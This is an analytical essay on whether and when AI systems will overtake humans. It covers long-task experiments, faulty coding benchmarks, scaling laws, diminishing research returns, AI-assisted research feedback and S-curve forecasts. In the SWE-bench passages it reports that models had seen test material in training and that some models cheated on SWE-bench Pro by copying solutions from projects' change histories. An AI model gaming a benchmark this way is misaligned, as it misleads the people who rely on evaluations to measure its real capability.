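To test how well models perform long tasks, Sinha and colleagues designed one in which only the length was hard. They gave each model a list that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. If "alone" stands for 46 and "brain" for −45, the correct totals after those two words are 46 and 1.

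The first experiment tested seven open models of different sizes, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of getting every total right through turn 15. Larger models kept their totals correct for many more turns than smaller ones. The gains from size did not seem to diminish, but the researchers chose not to fit a formula to them because each model family had at most four sizes.

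Another experiment gave models many words in a single turn and measured the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. This time the leading models of 2025 could reason in writing before they answered. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude-4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's figure would imply an accuracy of 99.99% per step and Gemini's 99.81%. A test of single steps would show almost no difference between these two models, although GPT-5 handles lists eighteen times as long.

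But the steps were not independent. In the experiments with many turns, models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers altered the record of a model's earlier answers. Even when every answer in the record was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they planted more false answers in the record, so mistakes led to more mistakes. Very large models largely overcame the effect of length over 100 turns, but not the effect of earlier mistakes. Planted errors did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer.

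The formula therefore overestimates how far a model will get if its mistakes lead to more mistakes. It underestimates a system that notices and fixes its mistakes, because it counts every mistake as a failure. In real jobs, unlike this one, the steps also vary in difficulty and there may be several ways to reach the goal. Sinha and colleagues call improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

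The researchers make a good case that the scale matters to anyone deciding whether further investment is worthwhile. Scaling laws show diminishing returns in a model's prediction error, but a customer may pay for the length of the job it can complete. The experiment is less relevant to whether machines will overtake people, since the researchers tested no people. If they had, a model that passed humans in accuracy per step would, under the formula's assumptions, have passed them in job length at the same moment.

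### Tests that end at 100%

A test with a maximum score can hide differences that rescaling would preserve, because any two systems that answer every question correctly get the same score, however much they differ otherwise. If the humans in the comparison also score 100%, the test cannot show that a machine has overtaken them.

Modern IQ tests have a related ceiling. They convert a person's rank in the population into a score, with the average at 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so 130 corresponds to roughly the top 2%. On this definition, the highest-ranking of eight billion people would score about 195. Giving a machine "an IQ of 300" would require a different scale, because the world has too few people for any rank to correspond to that score.

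Faulty questions can lower a test's ceiling below 100%. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from open-source projects, most of them in effect bug reports. A model receives the report and the code and writes a fix, which hidden tests check. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the slowdown came from the models or the questions.

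At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix under another name failed. In another, the tests covered three separate repairs, but the description mentioned only one. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the questions, since the benchmark also ranks its models, but it published these examples for others to check.

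The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them, the highest achievable score was about 84%. The last six months of progress removed less than a quarter of the remaining failures if the ceiling is 100%, but more than two thirds if it is 84%. The second figure suggests that the field is running out of solvable problems on the benchmark rather than ideas.

This calculation is rough, because models solved some of the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. Models from three companies could reproduce original fixes or the wording of problems, so they had evidently seen some of the material in training. That exposure raised their scores while the faulty tests lowered them.

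OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249.

If all the "broken" tasks were unsolvable, no model could score above about 70%, but the best model had already scored about 80%. This is partly because some faults make a task easier. The engineers judged that in 9.4% of the tasks the main fault was tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models were cheating by copying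 solutions from the projects' change histories. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. A plateau or a steep rise in scores on such a test is therefore only weak evidence about whether capability has a ceiling.

Faults like these also affect the human baseline. SWE-bench Verified's auditors considered the faulty problems extremely difficult or impossible for people too, so an engineer taking the test would lose marks for correct work, just as a model does. Someone who assumes that competent humans would score 100% sets the baseline too high and may conclude that machines have stalled below human level when they have already passed it. Giving people and machines the same test avoids this error.

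### Many abilities instead of one

So far we have assumed that some measure can rank all systems. Kelly denies this. He argues that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He says we have no way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and that a squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He accepts that machines will exceed us in many dimensions, but he doesn't expect any one machine to do everything better than we do. He points out that after two centuries of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

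*It's not Intelligence*, a post on the blog Conscious Entities, raises a similar objection to Harris's talk. It questions what machines are supposed to be getting better at, and distinguishes computation, inventiveness and agency. Computers calculate faster every year, but this need not make them better at human kinds of thinking. Inventiveness depends on what others have already found. For example, Hero of Alexandria could design a steam engine, but nobody in his day had the metallurgy to make strong boilers. Humans may therefore already be inventive enough to progress almost as fast as possible. Agency, the capacity to form desires and carry out plans, doesn't come in degrees, so machines could acquire it but never overtake us in it.

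The claim about agency is the least convincing. Even if a system either is or isn't an agent, what agents achieve varies by degree, such as the length of the plans they can carry out, and capability is about what they achieve. If an ability really is all or nothing, machines can at most match humans at it, but they keep their lead in other abilities. The author argues more convincingly that these qualities can exist separately, so progress in one doesn't guarantee progress in the others.

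Chalmers anticipated this kind of objection and restated his argument without the notion of intelligence. He relies only on specific capacities that we can compare between systems, and he accepts any numerical measure of a capacity that rises whenever the capacity does. An explosion then requires some capacity, such as programming ability, to amplify itself as the proportionality thesis assumes intelligence does. That capacity must also bring others with it, so that a large enough gain in programming ability produces a gain in, for example, some kind of reasoning.

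Machines can overtake humans without a capacity that amplifies itself, because people can improve them, and progress on a single ability is enough to support a claim about overtaking on that ability. Correlation between abilities matters only when we infer overtaking on one ability from progress on another, and it has to hold only up to the human level. Even this limited correlation can't be taken for granted. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which many psychologists attribute to a general intelligence, but Chalmers grants that such correlations may not carry over to artificial systems. Chess programs, for example, surpassed every human player without becoming good at anything else.

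When there are many abilities, "machines overtake humans" can mean that they do so on one, most or all of them. Suppose there were four abilities, each starting at 60 with the human level at 100, and each following a different one of the four curves in the previous section. Machines would overtake humans on one ability after 2.3 years, on two after 15 years and on three after about 1.1 trillion years, but would never overtake them on all four.

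Machines overtook humans on at least one ability long ago, since even a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic. Whether they have overtaken humans on most abilities depends on how the abilities are listed. Counting addition, multiplication and square roots separately gives machines three wins instead of one. Combining many benchmarks into a single figure, as Epoch AI does in its Capabilities Index, has the same problem, because the result depends on which benchmarks are included.

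Overtaking a person on all abilities takes as long as the ability that takes longest to overtake, and it never happens if even one ability has a ceiling at or below the human level. But this standard doesn't require anyone to decide how much each ability counts, because a machine that is better than a person at everything is better on any weighting. The comparison therefore makes sense even if intelligence has a hundred dimensions.

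Kelly thinks no machine will manage this because design involves trade-offs, and a general-purpose machine can't outperform specialised ones. That may be true, but the comparison is with humans, who are not the best possible specialists either. A general machine could lose to a chess program and still beat every person at chess. It could also use the chess program, and Kelly expects engineers to combine many kinds of thinking into larger systems.

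How demanding "all" is also depends on whose performance sets the standard. Kelly uses an average person. If the standard for each ability is instead the best human performance in the world, no human meets it for every ability, because the best chess player is not also the best mathematician and the best forecaster. A machine that outperformed everyone at everything, except the best mathematician at mathematics, would also fail to meet it.

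## Why each further gain costs more

Better AI systems have needed steeply rising inputs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that the compute behind notable models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff numbers at the leading companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Rising inputs do not by themselves prevent machines from overtaking humans, because returns can diminish forever without capability reaching a ceiling. It therefore matters whether each cause of diminishing returns only increases the inputs needed for the next improvement or also limits how capable machines can become with any amount of input.

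### Bigger models and more text

The best-documented case of a rising price is a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. They then fitted this formula to the results:

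loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. For a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the model's loss is the average over many tokens. N is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because no reader can be certain how a sentence will continue. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text. The second term is the extra error of a model that is too small to match the ideal predictor. The third is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

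Chinchilla, a model built to test these results, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text would bring the loss down to 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so this improvement would take about a hundred times as much compute. That hundredfold increase would roughly halve the avoidable part of the loss, and the next would roughly halve it again.

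In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the constants by reconstructing 240 of the original data points from a published chart. They found that the formula fitted these points badly. Members of the original team confirmed that the program searching for the best constants had stopped too early. The original paper had also rounded the constants too coarsely. The new fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

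| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Both versions have the same shape, but their floors differ by 0.13, slightly more than the reduction in loss from a hundredfold increase in compute under the 2022 constants. Those constants even give the 700-billion-parameter model a loss slightly below the 2024 floor. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the models it was fitted to well, but predicts less accurately the further it is extrapolated to larger amounts of compute. The floor is the prediction for infinite compute, the furthest possible extrapolation,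 which is another reason not to rely on either value.

The loss in the formula never falls below E, which limits how accurately a model can predict text. The formula has no term for what a model can do with its predictions, and small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. Gopher, an earlier model that used about as much compute as Chinchilla, had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens of text. The 2022 formula puts its loss at 1.99, only 0.06 above Chinchilla's. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Both scored above the average human rater (34.5%) and below the estimate for human experts (89.8%), and neither human score could have been predicted from the value of E.

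The formula also does not cover everything developers now do to improve a model. After first training a model on text, companies train it further, for example by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for this further training remain largely unpublished.

The fourth row of the table shows a more practical ceiling, which an input that stops growing can impose well before the loss reaches E. If the training text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, a model of unlimited size still has a loss of 1.85 under the 2022 constants, which is worse than the loss of a model ten times Chinchilla's size trained on ten times the text.

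### Exponential computing power, linear results

Prediction error is only distantly related to most things people want from computers. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured how performance improved with computing power in five fields with more practical measures of success: chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In each, computing power had to grow exponentially for performance to improve linearly. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with gains of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go, a third of a degree in the accuracy of three-day temperature forecasts, and 6.7 points out of 100 in the accuracy of predicted protein shapes.

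Chess is the best test of what such returns mean for overtaking, because we know the outcome. Programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year while their computing power grew by 38% a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, the extra computing power accounts for about 34 of those points. This may overstate hardware's share, since later programs also had better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues themselves mention a finding that a modern program would have matched Kasparov on a 1994 desktop computer. But Deep Blue's designers had expected a similar return from hardware, about 200 points per tenfold increase in speed.

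At that measured rate, a program that relied on computing power alone would need about 380,000 times as much to improve from an average player's 1500 points to Kasparov's 2851. Despite these severely diminishing returns, programs surpassed the best human players. In July 2021 the best program, Stockfish, had a rating of 3547, 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882. By the Elo formula, Carlsen at his peak would score about 2% against it.

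The programs could keep using more computing power because it was becoming exponentially cheaper. Thompson and colleagues warn that if chips stop getting cheaper, exponential increases in computing power will mean exponential increases in cost, and they expect progress in many fields to slow as a result. With a fixed budget, fixed prices and no better algorithms, a chess program would stop improving. Rising costs therefore limit how far anyone can progress unless their budget rises too.

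In oil exploration, further gains also become harder because companies use up the easier wells. A tenfold increase in computing power raised BP's drilling success rate by 43 percentage points, but depletion lowered it by 14 points a year. BP would have had to roughly double its computing power every year just to keep its success rate constant.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* draws on these results to argue against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad says that if performance rises only linearly while hardware grows exponentially, exponential growth in intelligence would need hardware to grow even faster. He notes that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and that few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good argument against inferring explosive growth in intelligence from the growth of hardware. Machines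 can still overtake a fixed human intelligence through steady linear progress.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Better methods can reduce the resources each gain requires. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the loss of the 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But people have to discover these methods, and discovering them may also require more resources over time.

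Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish near the surface are caught first, and those that remain are deeper and warier. He notes that the number of new drugs approved by American regulators per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15%.

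The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues studied Moore's law and found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same pace only because the industry put vastly more labour and capital into research. But the increase from one doubling to the next was modest. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled 21 or 22 times over that period, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before.

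Cunningham and colleagues apply economists' power law for diminishing returns to AI. Let A now stand for the efficiency of algorithms, so that when A doubles, developers need half as much compute to train a model of given capability. With constant research effort,

dA/dt = cA^(1−b)

where c depends on the effort and b measures how quickly research gets harder. If b is 0, A grows exponentially. If b is above 0, the percentage growth rate, cA^(−b), falls as A rises.

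To solve the equation, multiply both sides by bA^(b−1). The left side is then the rate at which A^b changes, and the right side is the constant bc. So A^b rises in a straight line:

A = (A₀^b + bct)^(1/b)

where A₀ is the starting level. In the long run A grows in proportion to t^(1/b). Growth slows in percentage terms, and each doubling takes 2^b times as long as the last, but A eventually passes every number.

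How much this matters depends on b. Suppose that machines start with a capability of 60, human capability is fixed at 100, and each doubling of A adds two points to machine capability. Suppose also that c is such that A^b doubles in the first year. Machine capability after t years is then 60 + (2/b) log₂(1 + t).

| b | Growth of A in the long run | Time for each doubling of A | Capability reaches 100 |
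|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | t⁵ | 1.15 times the last | after 15 years |
| 1 | t | twice the last | after about a million years |
| 2 | √t | four times the last | after about 1.1 trillion years |

The first row is the fast logarithm from the earlier examples, and the last row is the slow one. The first row is close to what happened in the chip industry, where each doubling took about 1.14 times as much research as the one before.

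The equation also covers the "complexity brake", which Walsh presents as a different source of diminishing returns. He quotes Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves, who used the term in 2011. They argued that the deeper we go into natural systems, the more specialised knowledge we need to describe them, and they expected this to slow progress towards understanding the mind. Walsh adds that the problems we must solve to raise intelligence may get harder faster than our systems improve, and mentions that some people see such a brake in theoretical physics. Increasing complexity of this kind amounts to a larger b. It could delay overtaking by centuries, but it would stop progress at some level only if it made the next step impossible rather than merely harder.

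*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses an equation with a ceiling, in which research productivity is proportional to (1 − x/X)², where x is capability and X is its limit. Halfway to the limit, a given effort produces a quarter of the gain it did at the start, and nine tenths of the way there it produces a hundredth. With constant effort, capability never reaches the limit. If the first half of the distance takes one year, machines are 80% of the way after four years and 90% after nine.

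Whether Burtsev's ceiling, X, prevents machines from overtaking humans depends on how high it is. He treats X as the limit of one research approach, and a major scientific advance could raise it. For illustration, he places human-like general competence at half of X and superintelligence at four fifths, so his model assumes that the ceiling is high enough for machines to overtake humans.

A bottleneck can also create a ceiling. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine tenths of the component processes can be sped up and the rest can't. However fast the nine tenths become, he says, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related case in which AI systems improve only one of two parts of the training process. If the two parts use equal compute at first, perfecting one only halves the total. The limit holds as long as the bottleneck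 remains, which gives people a strong reason to work on removing it.

Thorstad makes two further arguments. He argues first that explosive growth is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. This has little bearing on overtaking, which requires no unusual rate of growth. He also argues that hardware runs into physical constraints, such as heat and the size of atoms, and these do set ceilings on particular technologies. But he aims all of this at growth through many orders of magnitude, and he grants that falling research productivity may be no severe threat to research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. How far machines must improve to pass a given human level varies from task to task, and for some tasks a small advance may be enough.

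### When the inputs stop growing

Exponential growth in compute can turn logarithmic returns into steady progress, but only while that growth continues. In the earlier example, machines that gain one point per doubling of effective compute reached the human line in about twelve years. If investment stopped growing but hardware and algorithms kept improving at the rates Genewein and colleagues estimate, the machines would need about 18 years. If algorithms also stopped improving and hardware only kept getting cheaper, they would need 68.

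Investment can't keep growing at its recent pace for long. Spending that started at a thousandth of the world's output and grew 2.5-fold a year would exceed total output within eight years. One of the best arguments against an acceleration, according to Cunningham and colleagues, is that productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research, so that "we 'run out of GDP'". They cite an estimate that revenue has been growing about threefold a year, and much faster at some companies. But AI laboratories still get most of their money from outside investors, so their budgets depend on what investors expect as well as on what customers pay.

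The supply of chips and electricity also sets limits. Cunningham and colleagues report that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. The compute used in notable training runs has grown faster, at four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If both rates continued, the largest runs would use a growing share of the world's chips until no more were available. New data centres also need power and land. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

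Opinion is more divided about data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, who argues that most algorithmic progress comes from improvements in data, including better filtering of the text that models learn from. They think filtering gives a one-time boost. But they also cite an analysis that finds most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same amount of data. If so, data need not become a bottleneck. Developers may also be able to keep producing data for later stages of training, partly with the help of AI systems.

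Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year. If doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress, this steady growth implies that b is about 1, much higher than the 0.2 for chips. If staff and compute then stopped growing, efficiency would rise by the same absolute amount every year. After ten years it would be 12 times its present level, whereas continued tripling would make it 59,000 times as high. Progress would continue, but people used to the old pace would probably call it a plateau.

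Even this slow progress requires that better algorithms can make up for a lack of compute. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many improvements in algorithms have helped mainly at large scale. Their extreme illustration is C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. With T fixed at 100, capability rises with A until A reaches 100, and then stays at 10,000 however good the algorithms become. More compute raises this ceiling. The formula is deliberately crude, but it shows that a shortage of chips or power would stop progress, rather than slow it, only if no improvement in method could substitute for the missing input.

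### AI systems that help with the research

The calculations so far assume that people do the research, with staff and equipment as separate inputs. But AI systems now do part of this work, and better systems do more of it, so progress in AI increases the effort that goes into further progress. Further progress also gets harder. Cunningham and colleagues work out when the added effort outweighs the added difficulty, so that growth speeds up even though staff and compute stay the same. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

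Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They set this at 1 because both have been tripling yearly. The second is how much an additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort. The third is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 2.72, which they estimate at 6.5, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The second quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

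Cunningham and colleagues' best estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. In a survey Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Studies had found no clear gain when Anthropic launched its coding tool in February 2025, alongside a model 16 points below Opus 4.8. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold increase. They consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.

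Cunningham and colleagues also cite earlier work, including a 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, as evidence that past progress in software was not self-sustaining without additional feedback, such as AI's own contribution to research. By the new calculation, that contribution probably isn't yet enough to make progress self-sustaining.

This answer depends heavily on the return to research, which is uncertain. Other estimates in the same paper put the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency as high as tenfold. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, below the 9% estimate. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold, the return may be lower than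 1 and the threshold higher.

The laboratories' other measurements show that AI is contributing more to research, but not how much it speeds research up. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are an input to research, not a result. When the company compared its models with human researchers in choosing what to do next in AI research, Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but they still fail most of the complex debugging problems in the laboratories' tests.

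Fast progress does not prove that the feedback is strong. Burtsev points out that large budgets can produce rapid progress while each improvement contributes less and less to the next, and that a self-amplifying process can begin too slowly for anyone to notice. He derives a closely related threshold that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, so amplification can also end as an approach nears its limit. The time needed to build each new system also limits growth. If every improvement leads to 1.5 times as much improvement in the next generation, and a generation takes six months, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however much the laboratory spends between generations.

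He also shows that studying one company at a time can mislead. Suppose that each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other, through publications, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 more across the two laboratories, which is enough to sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

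The threshold matters much less for overtaking than for an intelligence explosion. Suppose staff and compute stop growing, b is 1, and algorithms become 12 times as efficient in ten years without AI help. If AI help adds 9% to research effort per point of capability, effort grows roughly as A^0.56, which lowers b in the equation from 1 to 0.44. Algorithms then become about 56 times as efficient in ten years. On the Epoch index, that is a gain of about 26 points instead of 16, where 16 points is the gap between the model of February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Growth still slows throughout, so there is no self-sustaining acceleration, but machines would reach any capability level within those 26 points sooner than they would without AI help.

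The calculation assumes that gains in research ability carry over to the ability in question, but Cunningham and colleagues think they may not. AI systems could become much better at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising algorithms, while improving slowly at work that needs judgement or data nobody has collected. Machines could then overtake AI researchers at much of their job but remain worse than people at work in other fields.

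## Whether a plateau can be predicted from past progress

If each gain takes more input than the last and inputs can't keep growing at their present rate, progress should slow at some point. People often generalize this into the rule that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. The rule holds for any growth that uses up something finite, but it doesn't specify where the curve flattens, which could be just below human level or a thousand times above it. The rule is therefore evidence against machines overtaking humans only if we can tell from past progress where the ceiling is.

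### Two curves with the same beginning

Take two logistic curves that start at 1 and share the same underlying growth rate r, but have ceilings of 100 and 1,000. At level x, each grows at the speed rx(1 − x/K), where K is its ceiling. If G is the level that pure exponential growth would have reached by a given time, the logistic curve stands at

x = K/(1 + (K − 1)/G)

| Pure exponential | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Higher curve ÷ lower curve |
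|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 1.08 |
| 30 | 23.3 | 29.2 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 500 | 5.5 |

The two curves differ by only 8% when pure exponential growth would have reached 10, so a forecaster couldn't distinguish them using data with ordinary noise. Suppose the human level is 200. The higher curve crosses it when the pure exponential would have reached about 250, and the lower curve never does. A forecaster with good data could distinguish the curves once they reached 50 and 91, but by then the exponential would be little more than one doubling from the point where the higher curve crosses the human level.

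The best clue to a ceiling is the inflection point, where absolute gains stop growing and start to shrink. A logistic curve reaches this point at half its ceiling, so the ceiling is twice the level there. This assumes that the slowdown is a mirror image of the speed-up, which is not true of every S-curve. The Gompertz curve, another common one, reaches its inflection point at 37% of its ceiling.

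METR's original study of long tasks, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), says that without any sign of progress levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

### Trends that stopped and trends that went on

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula for world population, fitted to estimates covering about two thousand years. The formula gives the population in year t as 179 billion divided by (2026.87 − t)^0.99. This grows faster than any exponential and becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, the date they used as their title.

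The formula worked well for a long time. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when there were about 5.3 billion, and 6.9 billion for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion. For 2020 it gives 27 billion, more than three times the true number. The percentage growth rate had peaked in the late 1960s, so the formula kept matching the total for about two decades after it had stopped describing the growth correctly. When the date arrived, the world had about 8.3 billion people.

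Aircraft speed levelled off more abruptly. The jet speed record rose from about 975 km/h in 1945 to about 3,530 km/h in 1976 and has not risen since. If it had kept growing at the same percentage rate for another fifty years, it would have passed 28,000 km/h, about the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), collects mistakes in the other direction. In countries with falling birth rates, United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that the decline was about to ease, but it continued. Official projections repeatedly showed new solar installations levelling off, but they kept growing. Alexander attributes the solar projections to a "World Energy Organization", but WEO stands for the *World Energy Outlook*, a yearly report by the International Energy Agency. The agency calls its projections scenarios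 rather than forecasts because they assume particular government policies, which partly excuses the errors.

Alexander chose his cases because the forecasters were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often a predicted plateau arrives on time. He claims only that growth that must eventually end need not end when somebody happens to be analysing it. He says the best way to forecast the end is to understand what produces the growth. For example, someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can predict where an epidemic will level off. By contrast, von Foerster's population formula had no term for how many children people wanted.

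### When one S-curve follows another

Alexander attributes the rise in the aircraft speed record to three or four generations of technology, such as propellers and then turbojets. Engineers improved each generation until it neared its limit, and then a better one replaced it. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for another generation, so this plateau was partly economic.

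Successive S-curves can combine into growth that looks exponential. Suppose each new method has a ceiling ten times as high as the last and arrives just as the last one flattens. Capability then rises about tenfold per method, although no single method produces exponential growth for long. If the methods arrive at ever longer intervals, overall growth slows, and if they stop arriving, capability levels off at the last method's ceiling. We can't infer from the shape of the current curve when the next method will arrive, or whether one will.

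One reason to expect new methods in AI is that developers have found them before. They first improved language models by making them larger and training them on more text, then by training them to reason in writing before they answer. When a method stalls, a wealthy industry also has a strong motive to find another. And machines need only a limited number of new methods to pass a fixed level of human intelligence, perhaps one or none.

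But having a reason to seek an improvement doesn't guarantee finding one. A series of manufacturing innovations cut the price of nails by more than 90%, but the price stopped falling in the middle of the twentieth century and has since risen slightly, even though people still had every reason to want cheaper nails. A run of past breakthroughs is also weaker evidence than it looks, since we pay attention to AI largely because its breakthroughs kept coming, and fields that stalled after their first breakthrough attract fewer forecasters.

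### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

The first mistake on Alexander's list is a forecast about AI that uses METR's time horizons. METR gives models software tasks that skilled people have also done, and measures a task's length by how long those people took. For each model, it fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of task length rises. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%.

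Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the fit implied that horizons would never reach twice their mid-2025 level.

The choice of scale strongly affected the result. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizons themselves, whereas METR minimises the squared error in their logarithms. Without logarithms, missing a 4-minute horizon by half adds 4 to the total error, while missing a 150-minute horizon by a tenth adds 225, so the last few models largely determine the curve. The S-curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had not fitted its curve to minimise this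 error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are unfair.

Its second model multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. The first curve's inflection point came in November 2024, and the fit placed the second curve's in June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. The paper leaves it to people who know the field to judge whether to expect one.

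Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about such products, for k logistic curves that begin together but reach their inflection points one after another, at equal intervals. At first the product grows at k times the rate of a single curve. Each time a curve flattens, the product's growth rate drops by about the rate of one curve, and after the last inflection the product is within a factor of four of its ceiling. Doubling times should therefore lengthen if the set of technologies is fixed. But METR (2026) puts the doubling time in its measurements at 131 days for models since 2023, down from about seven months in the original study. To explain that, new technologies would have to keep arriving or old ones would have to speed up.

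The simple S-curve failed almost at once. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the paper appeared, and that these stayed on the exponential trend. GPT-5, which came out two months after the supposed inflection, has a time horizon of 214 minutes. A simple S-curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection, so the ceiling should have been below about seven hours. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the new models, at about 12 hours on the same tasks.

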